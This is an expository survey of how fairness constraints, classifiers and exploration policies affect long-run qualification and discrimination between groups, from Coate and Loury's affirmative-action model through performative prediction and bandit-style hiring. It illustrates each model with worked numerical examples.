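Assuming that firms can see how much each applicant has trained reverses Coate and Loury's result. Firms cannot fill the quota with untrained applicants, who are rejected however low the requirement. The permanent market adds a further incentive, because workers keep a skilled job there only if their record suggests consistent effort. In Coate and Loury's model, firms see only the result of a noisy test, and the lower standard rewards people who have not trained.

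The convergence proof also works only if reputation has a mild effect on training. Suppose a 10-point lead in reputation gives the next generation an 8-point lead in qualification, and half of that lead carries over into performance at work. A 30-point gap then shrinks to 12 points, then about 5, then about 2. But if the same 10-point lead in reputation produced a 25-point lead in qualification, and half still carried over, the gap would grow by a quarter each generation. Hu and Chen treat reputation as never widening a gap this way, which seems closer to an assumption than a finding.

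Hu and Chen also prove that when firms want more skilled workers than they can find and pay cannot rise further, parity makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Members of the advantaged group who lose a temporary place would not have won a permanent job anyway. That comparison leaves out what those workers would have earned in the temporary market, even though they had thought a place there was worth training for. They also acknowledge that outcomes on the way to equality may not satisfy any usual definition of fairness.

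### When parity makes groups equally qualified

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study the question more generally. The institution in their model can see exactly who is qualified, so without a constraint it accepts all qualified applicants and no others. To comply with parity, it can either reject some qualified people from the advantaged group (under-acceptance) or accept some unqualified people from the disadvantaged group (over-acceptance).

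The institution chooses between them much as Coate and Loury's employer does. If it gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 3 from accepting an unqualified one, it over-accepts when the advantaged group makes up more than three-quarters of applicants. It then accepts a fraction of the other group's unqualified people equal to the gap in qualification rates divided by that group's unqualified share. With qualification rates of 80% and 40%, this fraction is two-thirds, the same share of failures that employers accepted in the first generation under the quota.

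The models differ in how people respond. Coate and Loury derive the response from wages and training costs. Mouzannar and colleagues let the share of qualified people who stay qualified, and the share of unqualified people who become qualified, depend in almost any way on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution accepts from their group.

Suppose, for example, that only the group's overall acceptance rate matters. If the institution accepts at least 60% of a group, 90% of its qualified people and 40% of its unqualified people are succeeded by qualified people in the next round. If it accepts fewer, the figures are 70% and 20%. Without parity, one group can stay 80% qualified and the other 40% qualified indefinitely. With over-acceptance, the institution accepts 80% of both groups, and the disadvantaged group's qualification rate rises from 40% to 60%, 70% and 75%, approaching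 80%.

The same rule, starting from the same rates, led to 20% in Coate and Loury's model. Workers in that model compare their chances with and without training, so accepting unqualified people makes training less worthwhile. The result is reversed here because this model assumes that a higher acceptance rate encourages the whole group, even though many of those accepted were unqualified.

Under-acceptance leads to equality more reliably, but at a lower level. If the two groups in this example were equally large, the institution would accept only 40% of each. The advantaged group would then fall from 80% to 60%, 50% and 45%, approaching the other group's 40%. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance leads to equality under fairly general conditions, mainly that qualified people are always at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become so. In the long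 run, the institution does no better than it would without parity and may do worse. Mouzannar and colleagues cannot guarantee that over-acceptance leads to equality, and it can even prevent equality that would have come about on its own. When it does lead to equality, the institution does at least as well as it would have without parity.

If the groups would have converged anyway, over-acceptance can still yield a net gain by speeding up convergence, but the condition that guarantees this is hard to meet. To meet it with a 90% majority and the payoffs above, parity would have to close the gap about 31 times as fast as it would close without the constraint.

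Mouzannar and colleagues connect over-acceptance with the dispute over the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that admitting less qualified students eventually leaves fewer qualified people. In their model, the claim can hold or fail depending on how people respond. Acceptance might raise qualification directly, if people learn on the job or at university. It might also provide role models, but Fang and Moro use a model by Kim-Sau Chung to describe a problem with that argument. If a person's success encourages others only because it is evidence that the market rewards training, people who know about the quota will learn nothing from a success that the quota produced.

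## Classifiers retrained on people who respond to them

Coate and Loury's employer sees a single score and sets a threshold for each group. An institution that uses a modern classifier sees many features, often applies one rule to everyone, and refits that rule as new data arrive. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to this case. It also allows equally qualified people from different groups to have different features. For example, writers of recommendation letters tend to describe competent men and women differently.

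### How the loop runs

In each round, the institution picks the classifier that earns it the most from the current population, given its gain from each qualified person it accepts and its loss from each unqualified one. A new batch of people then see how the classifier treats their group and decide whether to invest. As in Coate and Loury's model, investing is worth the reward multiplied by the difference between the group's true and false positive rates. The institution then refits the classifier to the new population.

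When the institution uses one classifier for everyone, the groups affect each other. If more people in group A invest, the institution has more to gain from classifying A well, and the rule it then chooses may be worse for group B.

Under a single classifier, a gap in qualification between groups can last only if the groups differ in investment costs or in the features of their qualified or unqualified members. Without these differences, the classifier works like a common standard in Coate and Loury's model and makes the groups equally qualified.

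### When some rule classifies everyone correctly

Machine-learning theorists call a problem realizable if some available rule makes no errors. The institution then does best with that rule whether 10% or 90% of a group is qualified, because it can tell who is qualified from individual evidence, without relying on a belief about the group. The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero, so investing is worth the full reward. In every group, everyone whose cost of investing is below the reward invests. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which anyone is qualified.

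A nearly perfect rule leads almost as many people to invest as a perfect one. Suppose the reward is 0.8, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the institution gains 1 from a qualified person and loses 1 from an unqualified one. A perfect rule would lead 80% of a group to invest. If the best rule wrongly rejects 2% of qualified people and wrongly accepts 2% of unqualified ones, the theorem guarantees that at least 72% will invest in the long run, if the group starts between 20% and 80% qualified. This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as errors increase. With error rates of 10%, it is only 40%, no better than the bad outcome in Coate and Loury's three-score example.

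### One rule for two groups

Often each group has a perfect classification rule, but no single rule is perfect for both. In one of the paper's examples, applicants have two features and are plotted on a plane, where they form a round, bell-shaped cloud around the centre. In each group, a straight line through the centre separates the qualified half from the unqualified half, but B's line is at an angle to A's. In two of the four wedges formed by these lines, applicants with identical features are qualified if they belong to one group and unqualified if they belong to the other, so no rule that ignores group membership can classify them all correctly.

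Suppose the groups are equally large, the lines are 45 degrees apart, the reward is 0.8 and costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the institution uses A's line, it misclassifies everyone from B who lies in either of the 45-degree wedges between the lines. Each wedge covers a quarter of its side of B's line, so the institution rejects a quarter of B's qualified people and accepts a quarter of the unqualified ones. Investing is then worth 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4 to a member of B.

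| Rule in use | True and false positive rates, A | True and false positive rates, B | A qualified | B qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's line | 100%, 0% | 75%, 25% | 80% | 40% |
| Halfway between | 87.5%, 12.5% | 87.5%, 12.5% | 60% | 60% |
| B's line | 75%, 25% | 100%, 0% | 40% | 80% |

Which outcome lasts depends on the institution's payoffs. Suppose it gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 0.5 from accepting an unqualified one. Rejecting a qualified person is then the worse error, so the institution cares most about accuracy in the group with more qualified people. When A is 80% qualified and B is 40%, the institution loses 17.5 to errors for every 100 applicants from each group if it uses A's line, 20 if it uses the halfway line, and 22.5 if it uses B's line. It therefore keeps A's line, and the groups stay at 80% and 40%. The opposite outcome is stable for the same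 reason.

The balanced outcome is fragile. When both groups are 60% qualified, every line between A's and B's gives the institution the same payoff, and it could happen to use the halfway one. But if a sampling error made A appear 61% qualified, A's line would give the highest payoff, and a round later the groups would be 80% and 40% qualified. The institution would have no reason to go back, since it earns 102.5 at the unequal outcome and 100 at the equal one.

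Unlike Coate and Loury's employers, the institution here applies the same rule to everyone. The rule suits A because more of A's members are qualified, and B falls behind as a result. Neither group has an inherent disadvantage, so the starting point decides which one falls behind, as in the older models.

If the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, the groups' qualification rates never settle. Accuracy in the less qualified group matters most to the institution, so it switches to that group's line. That group then invests more and overtakes the other, and the institution switches back. The two groups' rates swap between 80% and 40% every round.

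In a second example, each person has a single score between 0 and 1. People in group A are qualified if they score above 0.4, and people in group B if they score above 0.8. The groups are equally large, the institution gains as much from a qualified person as it loses from an unqualified one, and the reward is 0.6.

| Threshold | A qualified | B qualified | Error that weakens the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
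| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | Accepts half of B's unqualified people |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | Some errors in both groups |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | Rejects two-thirds of A's qualified people |

Again the two unequal outcomes are stable and the equal one is not. A group can therefore lose its incentive to invest if the rule is either too lenient or too strict. Both unequal outcomes are stable only when the reward is between about 0.545 and 0.692. (The main text of the paper gives the general limits in reverse order, but the proof in its appendix gives them correctly.) Below that range only the threshold of 0.8 is stable, and above it only 0.4 is, because a high reward makes more people qualified and so allows the institution to be lenient.

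### Separate classifiers for each group

One remedy is to fit a separate classifier to each group, which Liu and colleagues call decoupling. This works completely if each group has its own perfect rule. In the example with the two lines, both groups reach 80%. No group does worse than under a shared rule, and at least one does better if no shared rule is perfect.

But if the features don't separate qualified from unqualified people even within a group, the group can again have several equilibria. Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of features, with Coate and Loury's result as a special case. A group that starts with a low qualification rate can then stay at a low rate.

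In Coate and Loury's three-score example, employers already use a separate threshold for each group, and a shared one would raise B from 40% to 80% if most applicants came from A. Separating the groups helps when the main problem is that the same features mean different things in each group, but it can keep a group at a poor starting point when the features are just noisy.

Liu and colleagues studied noisy features in a simulation based on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, labelled by race and by whether the person later fell 90 days behind on a debt. In every group, the scores of people who repaid overlapped widely with those of people who defaulted. The simulation treats repayment as the result of an earlier investment, such as finding a stable job, and uses invented costs for that investment.

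When costs were spread evenly, separate classifiers raised the final qualification rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, all by less than 3 percentage points. The effect was much larger when costs clustered around two values, which can give a group more than one stable outcome. In simulations with only the Asian and Hispanic groups, some starting points led one group to invest far less under separate classifiers than under a shared one. Which group this was depended on how the costs were spread. Liu and colleagues warn against drawing policy advice from these results, since the model is a crude description of lending.

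### Subsidies for investment

Subsidies do not require the institution to know anyone's group when it classifies them. They matter most when one group also faces higher costs. In the example with the two lines, suppose B's costs run from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1. Even if the institution used B's line, only 32% of B would invest, against 40% of A, so the institution would switch to A's line. The only lasting outcome is that 80% of A and 16% of B invest. Now suppose the government pays 36% of each B member's costs, which lowers the highest cost to 1.6.

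| | A qualified | B qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier, no subsidy | 80% | 16% |
| Shared classifier with subsidy, A's line | 80% | 25% |
| Shared classifier with subsidy, B's line | 40% | 50% |
| Separate classifiers, no subsidy | 80% | 32% |
| Separate classifiers with subsidy | 80% | 50% |

The subsidy helps B whichever line the institution uses. It also makes possible an outcome in which A does much worse, although an institution that already uses A's line would have no reason to switch. In this example the two remedies work best together, because the subsidy addresses B's costs and the separate classifier addresses B's features.

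Liu and colleagues prove that lower costs always create a better equilibrium, even with noisy features, but the group may not reach it. In the credit simulation, reducing the Black group's average cost mostly raised its investment, under both shared and separate classifiers. Large subsidies reduced investment in the other groups. When the average cost fell below 0.35, the Black group's investment rate also dropped, and in at least one such case, under separate classifiers, the rate had begun to cycle instead of settling.

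All these results assume that the institution knows its error rates for the whole population. In practice, it observes outcomes only for the people it accepts, which is a separate obstacle to learning.

### When the decision itself changes people

In the models so far, people change only by investing before a decision is made about them, but a loan also changes the borrower afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled one round of this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, a borrower who defaults loses 150, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. A loan therefore raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of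 repaying.

An invented group shows what happens as the bank lends to more people, starting with the safest fifth.

| Share of group that gets a loan | Chance of repayment in the fifth just added | Bank's gain per added loan | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | −0.25 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −1 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −2 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 40% | −2 | −12.75 |

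Liu, Dean and colleagues call the relation in the last column the outcome curve. Without any constraint, the bank lends to 20% of the group. Lending to slightly more would help the group, but demographic parity can make the bank lend to far too many. Suppose the other group makes up 90% of applicants and 80% of its members are safe borrowers who each earn the bank 0.75. As with Coate and Loury's quota, the bank complies most cheaply by accepting more people from the small group. Each added loan there costs it at most 2, whereas rejecting nine safe borrowers from the large group instead would cost it 6.75. The bank therefore lends to 80% of the small group, and that group's average score falls.

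In the simulation, which used the same 2003 credit scores, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on scores as unconstrained lending. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that neither rule did harm. Liu, Dean and colleagues also found other settings in which equal opportunity does harm and parity helps. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already accepts a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

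They also show that fairness rules are less likely to overshoot when the bank underestimates a group's scores. They propose instead to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the table, that would mean lending to 40% of the group and would halve the bank's profit from it. The bank would need to know how loans affect people, which is harder to learn than who repays.

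### Whether acceptance encourages or discourages

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models such effects over many rounds. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepts them. Acceptance may give people resources that help them stay or become qualified (a "leg-up"), or it may reduce their motivation.

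The hiring test from the first section illustrates both cases. Accepting middle scores as well as high ones raises its true positive rate from 60% to 80% and its false positive rate from 10% to 30%. If acceptance gives people a leg-up, 90% of qualified people stay qualified and 40% of unqualified people become qualified after being accepted, compared with 70% and 20% after being rejected. The lower threshold then raises the group's long-run qualification rate from 55% to 65%. If acceptance instead discourages people, so that the rates are 70% and 20% after acceptance and 90% and 40% after rejection, the lower threshold reduces the long-run qualification rate from 63% to 57%.

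Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for fairness rules when only one equilibrium is possible. If the groups have the same features but respond differently to decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap in qualification rates when acceptance helps people qualify later, and widen it when acceptance reduces their motivation to qualify. If the groups' features differ but their qualification rates would be equal without a fairness rule, either rule makes those rates unequal. Measures that help people become or stay qualified always raise a group's long-run qualification rate, whether acceptance mainly helps or discourages people.

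In their simulation with the credit scores, which assumed a leg-up, parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. This reverses the ranking in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which used the same data. The credit records show people's scores and whether they later defaulted, but not how a different lending rule would have changed them. Each team had to make an assumption about that effect, and the assumption largely determines which rule looks better.

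### Stable classifiers that perform badly

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A classifier is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable classifier whose losses are close to the lowest possible. Roughly, the population must not change much when the classifier does. The example with the two lines is far from meeting these conditions, because a one-point difference between the groups changes the best rule completely.

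Stability is also a weak standard. Both lasting outcomes in Coate and Loury's three-score example meet it, although employers earn about four times as much at one as at the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points settle on the model with the highest possible loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence results to any algorithm that, over time, does on average about as well as the best fixed model in hindsight. This makes stability easier to reach but does not guarantee a good stable point.

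The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the delayed-impact model fits easily into this theory. It also cites several studies of fairness after deployment, including one by Mishler and Dalmasso, who found that a model can be fair on its training data and become unfair once people respond to it.

### Fairness measured after people respond

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) revisited the lending model and found that, despite the usual conflict between fairness and profit, a fairer rule can end up cheaper for the lender once borrowers' responses are taken into account. Suppose a borrower has exactly an 80% chance of repaying, at which the bank breaks even. If she repays, her chance rises to 85%, and the bank can expect to earn 0.25 on her next loan. If she defaults, the bank turns her down next time. Lending to her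 now is therefore worth 0.2 to the bank in the next round, while rejecting her is worth nothing.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight can do better for both itself and the disadvantaged group by giving it more. This holds when fairness means improving the disadvantaged group's position without rejecting more people from the advantaged group. If the rule also makes the bank stricter with the advantaged group, the result holds only if the bank gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged one. The comparison counts only the bank's results after people have responded, so it omits the fairer rule's initial cost. That cost is close to zero for borrowers near the break-even point but grows as the bank lends to riskier people.

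This revises the 2018 result without contradicting it. With the earlier score changes, borrowers whose chance of repaying is between two-thirds and 80% gain from a loan on average, so a small increase in lending can help both the lender and borrowers, while a large one still harms borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that measures success by accuracy can appear to gain when borrowers default and their scores fall, because it can then reject them with more confidence.

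In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, who applied more often if their group was wealthier and had recently received more loans. They trained lending programs to anticipate this response. A program trained for equal opportunity soon met its target and then behaved much like one trained only for profit. Men started out wealthier and applied about four times as often as women under this program, and the final wealth gap was about 1,087, compared with 1,181 under the program trained only for profit. A program penalised for the wealth gap reduced it to 47 and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

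Palit and colleagues present this as a reproduction of delayed impact, but the mechanism is different. A default in their simulator doesn't make the borrower poorer, so lending can't directly harm anyone. Equal opportunity fails there because it protects only those who apply, and women gradually stop applying.

Constraining outcomes may not require large losses. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) analyses a policy that selects people from both groups who succeeded in the previous round. Under fairly strong assumptions, the policy narrows the gap in average scores, and the lasting loss is small if selected people rarely fail.

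Whether a policy counts as fair still depends on the outcome chosen. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness as an equal average gain in qualification across groups. A policy under which one group went from 80% to 90% qualified and the other from 40% to 50% would meet that standard, even though the 40-point gap remained. A penalty on the gap itself, like the one in Palit and colleagues' simulator, would still apply in full.

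## Learning only from the people who are hired

An institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, an obstacle to learning that the previous section's models left out. False beliefs can therefore persist despite a great deal of data.

In the hiring example from the first section, suppose 70 in 100 applicants from group B are qualified, but the employer believes only 30 are. It hires only high scorers and expects 72% of them to be qualified. In fact 93% are, so the employer soon discovers its mistake from its records. But if it believes that only 5 in 100 applicants are qualified, then by Bayes' rule it gives even a high scorer just a 24% chance of being qualified. It therefore hires nobody from B and never sees any evidence against its belief. With these numbers, the same happens for any belief below one in seven. A belief that is too favourable doesn't last, because the employer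 acts on it and finds that fewer of the people it hires are qualified than it expected.

Unlike the stereotype in Coate and Loury's model, this belief is false, and an employer could discover that by trying out a few applicants. It is therefore puzzling that no employer would do so.

### Exploration and regret

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Suppose one machine pays $1 on 50% of plays. A second pays $1 on 60% of plays, but the gambler tried it once and lost. If she always plays the machine with the best record, she will never go back to the better one. To find out that it is better, she has to explore, which means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn from the outcome.

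Regret is a gambler's total shortfall compared with someone who knew the average payouts from the start. A gambler stuck on the first machine falls short by 0.1 per play on average, so her regret is 100 after 1,000 plays and 1,000 after 10,000. If regret grew only in proportion to the square root of the number of plays, it would go from 100 to about 316 over the same stretch, and the average shortfall per play would shrink towards zero.

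An employer that hires many people has some reason to explore, meaning to hire partly to learn about a group's productivity. Lepage (2020) models employers who learn about a group only through their own hires and weigh the value of that learning against current profit. But an employer that hires only once gains nothing from exploring, even if every later employer would benefit from what it learned.

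### A separate regression for each group

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a hiring market made up of such employers. Firms arrive one after another, and each hires one worker from a new set of candidates. A firm sees each candidate's group and features, such as exam results and references, but learns the worker's skill only after hiring. It then shares the result with all later firms.

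Firms predict skill from features by regression, and they fit a separate regression to each group's past hires. This is sensible because the same letter of recommendation or exam grade may mean different things in different groups. In the main version of the model, however, the groups are identical and the true relation between features and skill is the same for both, though the firms don't know that. If they pooled their data, a few unlucky hires from the smaller group would hardly affect the predictions. Separate classifiers are a remedy in the model of Liu, Wilson and colleagues, but here they leave the smaller group with too little data.

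Each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, which in bandit terms makes the market a greedy gambler.

A simple case has one feature, x, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and skill equals x plus luck. The true coefficient on x is therefore 1. Firms estimate it with ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls estimates towards zero when data are scarce. With the setting in Komiyama and Noda's simulations, the formula is

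estimated coefficient = sum of (x × skill) / (sum of x² + 1)

Suppose firms have seen one minority worker, whose x was 3 but who performed at 1.67 through bad luck. The estimate is then 3 × 1.67 / (9 + 1), or 0.5, so firms rate every minority candidate at half their true worth. If luck has a standard deviation of 2, as in the simulations, luck at least this bad happens about a quarter of the time. Ridge regression also lowers the estimate slightly. Without any bad luck, one hire with an x of 3 would give 0.9, while ten such hires would give 0.99.

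### Why the size of the majority matters

Whether firms discover the error depends on how many majority candidates apply for each job. The table assumes one minority candidate per job, a correct coefficient of 1 for the majority and an estimate of 0.5 for the minority.

| Majority candidates per job | Minority's chance if rated correctly | Minority's chance at 0.5 | Chance of no minority hire in 1,000 jobs |
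|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,400 | 48% |
| 30 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 140,000 | 99% |

Against a single rival, the minority candidate is hired whenever the rival happens to be weak. This happens fairly often, and one hire may be enough to raise the estimate substantially. If the next minority worker hired has an x of 4 and performs at 4, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.81. But among ten rivals, at least one is nearly always good, so only an extraordinary minority candidate is hired.

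Komiyama and Noda proved two theorems about this problem. In the first, one candidate from each group applies for each job, and expected regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of hires, N. The error in an estimate based on n hires shrinks like 1/√n, and these errors add up over N hires to a total proportional to √N. The result depends on candidates varying enough, because firms explore only by accident, when the majority candidate is poor. If the standard deviation of x were 1 instead of 2, the minority candidate in the example would win only one job in 11.

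The second theorem assumes one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates for each job, where N is the number of hires. This threshold is about 10 for a thousand hires and 20 for a million. There is then a substantial chance of what Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation, in which firms never hire from the minority again after the first few hires. Expected regret grows roughly in proportion to N.

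The logarithm comes from a coin-tossing argument. Each majority candidate has an even chance of being above average, so the chance that all ten majority candidates for a job are below average is 1 in 1,024. The chance that this never happens in 1,000 jobs is about 38%. The best of 1,000 minority candidates typically has an x of about 9.5. If firms put the minority's coefficient below about 0.3, they rate even that person below an average majority candidate. An early estimate this low is unlucky but not very rare, and the theorem requires only a modest chance of it.

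However, "perpetual" is relative to the number of hires. If ten majority candidates applied for each job, a minority candidate would eventually be hired.

Firms also lose surprisingly little by ignoring minority candidates. With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate, the average loss is about 0.1 per hire, when the best of the ten has an x of about 6. Regret grows in proportion to N and minority workers lose every job, but the firm loses less than 2% of its output, so even a firm that understood the problem might not think it worth fixing.

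Komiyama and Noda checked the theorems in simulations of 1,000 hires each, repeated 4,000 times. Two minority candidates applied for each job, along with 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equally large and became more frequent as the majority grew.

### Paying firms to explore

Since exploration benefits later firms, the government could pay for it. Komiyama and Noda's first proposal uses a standard bandit method, the upper confidence bound. This method ranks each option by the highest value still plausible given the data, so an option that has rarely been tried can rank above one with a higher estimated value.

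Suppose the minority's estimated coefficient is 0.5 with a margin of error of 0.7, while the majority's is 1 with a margin of 0.05. A minority candidate with an x of 4 has an estimated skill of 2, but it could plausibly be as high as 4.8. A majority candidate with an x of 4.2 has an estimated skill of 4.2, which could plausibly be as high as 4.41. The government offers the firm the difference between the estimate and the upper figure, which is 2.8 for the minority candidate and 0.21 for the majority one. The firm then does best to hire the minority candidate, and the result narrows the margin of error for later candidates.

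Under this rule, regret grows only like √N, however unequal the groups are in size. But some uncertainty always remains, so the subsidies never stop entirely, and their total also grows like √N.

A hybrid rule drops a candidate's subsidy when the amount falls below a cutoff tied to the ordinary spread of predicted skill in the candidate's group. From then on, chance differences between candidates lead firms to hire from both groups often enough to keep learning about each. In the example, with the setting used in the simulations, the cutoff is 1 for the minority and 2 for the majority, so only the minority candidate would still attract a subsidy. Regret grows at the same rate as under the permanent subsidy, while total spending stays nearly constant however many hires follow. In the simulations, the hybrid had slightly lower regret than the permanent subsidy and cost much less.

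The government could spend even less by paying only the minimum needed to change the firm's decision (2.2 in the example), but it would need to know the features of the candidates the firm rejected.

A blunter alternative is to make firms hire from each group in proportion to its size for a fixed trial period, then let them hire as they choose. In the simulations, the trial period had to last at least 50 hires to control perpetual underestimation. The hybrid avoided the problem completely, and its cheapest version cost less than a trial period of 20 hires or more.

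These policies cannot produce a patronizing equilibrium, because workers in the model don't choose how skilled to be. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers did choose, underestimation would also discourage the minority from training. They don't examine whether a subsidy could discourage training, as Coate and Loury's quota can.

### The Rooney Rule

The Rooney Rule requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate but lets them hire whomever they like. The National Football League introduced it for head coaches and other senior staff and named it after Dan Rooney, who had chaired the league's diversity committee. Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of it.

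Komiyama and Noda studied the rule by adding an interview stage. A firm picks two finalists by predicted skill, learns something more about each in an interview, and hires the better one. Without the rule, firms facing a large majority tend to pick two majority finalists, so interviews don't help a group that firms underestimate. The rule requires one finalist from each group, so a minority finalist can be hired by interviewing well. If what an interview reveals about a person's skill has a standard deviation of 2, and the coefficient is still wrongly at 0.5, the minority finalist beats the best of ten majority candidates about 8% of the time, instead of once in 1,400. The rule helps much less if interviews reveal little.

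A permanent rule keeps causing a loss per hire even after firms have learned the truth. With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate, the minority candidate is among the best two only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, a stronger majority candidate who might have won the job loses an interview because of the rule. Komiyama and Noda consider a permanent rule potentially unfair to the people it displaces. In their simulation, it had higher regret than no rule. Dropping the rule after 100 hires gave lower regret than either and made hiring fairer.

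The rule can have different effects under other assumptions. Komiyama and Noda cite earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which the recruiter is unconsciously biased and the rule can raise both the quality of hires and the minority's share. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, cites a 2025 paper by Farajollahzadeh and colleagues in which the rule may fail to improve hiring, especially when firms compete for the same candidates.

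### Jobs that record successes and jobs that record failures

Exploration does not always restore equality. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) consider an employer who plans ahead, explores as much as is worthwhile and always holds correct beliefs. The employer learns about individual workers rather than groups. Two workers, a and b, compete for one job, and a is very slightly more likely to be good.

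The outcome depends on what kind of information the job reveals about workers. In some jobs, good workers occasionally have a visible success and poor workers never do. Bardhi and colleagues call these successes breakthroughs and suggest high-stakes sales and professional sport as examples. The employer starts with worker *a*, but its opinion of *a* falls each day without a success. Suppose *a* has a 51% chance of being good and *b* a 50% chance, and a good worker has one success a year on average. If *a* has no success, the employer's opinion of *a* falls to its opinion of *b* after about two weeks, and it then divides the work equally between them. This period would be shorter if the initial difference were smaller.

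In other jobs, such as flying airliners or routine surgery, poor workers occasionally have a visible failure, or breakdown, and good workers never do. Each day without a failure now raises the employer's opinion of a, so a keeps the job until something goes wrong. Worker b gets a chance only if a turns out to be poor, and has to wait for the failure that reveals it. As the initial difference between the workers shrinks to nothing, b's expected lifetime earnings approach this fraction of a's:

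(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

Here p is the chance that a is good, λ is the rate at which a poor worker fails, and r is the rate at which people discount future pay. If p is 0.5, a poor worker fails once a year on average and r is 5% a year, then b can expect 48% of what a earns. If p is 0.8, b can expect only 19%, because a is less likely to ever lose the job. Faster learning helps b somewhat, but even if employers spotted poor workers instantly, b could expect only a fraction 1 − p of what a earns.

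When a job can reveal both successes and failures, a tiny initial difference fades or grows depending on which are more frequent. Onuchic adds that an employer who could choose would prefer to learn from successes.

Bardhi and colleagues also extended the model to a large market with more workers than jobs. When employers learn from failures, inequality grows as jobs become scarcer. Flexible wages don't remove this inequality. Group b's workers could offer to work for less, but group a's workers would match the offer, because a period of employment without failures raises their later pay too. Even if workers can pay for a job, up to some limit, b's workers wait just as long.

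Paying this employer to explore would not address the problem, because it already explores efficiently. A better remedy is to hide group membership at the hiring stage. When the groups are almost equally good, this equalises the workers' prospects and barely reduces the employer's payoff. A pass-fail interview helps less. Even if it is nearly perfect, b goes first only when b passes and a fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time. A finely graded score works better because it leaves few ties for the employer to break by group membership.

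As evidence, Bardhi and colleagues cite Heather Sarsons's study of surgeons, in which women were at a disadvantage in referrals despite having similar ability to men. They also suggest that their model may explain why racial gaps in pay and employment are large in low-skill jobs but not in high-skill ones, if employers in low-skill jobs mostly watch for failures. These patterns fit the theory but don't test it against the alternatives. Bardhi and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of jobs needs more empirical work, and propose checking whether recorded performance in an occupation has a long tail of successes or of failures.

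### Buyers who read the same rating differently

Online platforms collect ratings from every customer, but like employers, they get data only on the people who are chosen, in this case the sellers whom buyers pick. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) shows how this can lead buyers to treat equally rated sellers differently depending on their group.

In their model, each seller has a good or a bad rating, and a seller's true quality changes from time to time. A wrong rating has some chance of being corrected after each sale. A good rating is therefore more reliable if the seller trades often, because customers have had more chances to expose a decline. For good-rated sellers, the chance of high quality is

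1 − δ / (2δ + s × α)

where δ is the rate at which quality changes, s is the number of sales per year and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. Suppose δ is 0.1 a year and α is one half. If good-rated sellers in group 1 make four sales a year, 95% of them are of high quality. If those in group 2 make one sale a year, the figure is 86%. Buyers then have a reason to prefer group 1, and their preference keeps group 1's ratings more accurate.

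More sales also make a bad rating more reliable, but this deters buyers, so any extra attention to one group's bad-rated sellers corrects itself.

In Che and colleagues' model, the groups have the same underlying quality, and the rating system treats them identically. Buyers' beliefs are accurate, as in Coate and Loury's model, but here sellers make no investment, and the difference between groups comes only from where buyers look. Che and colleagues conclude that a fair algorithm may not be enough if its users can interpret its output differently for different groups.

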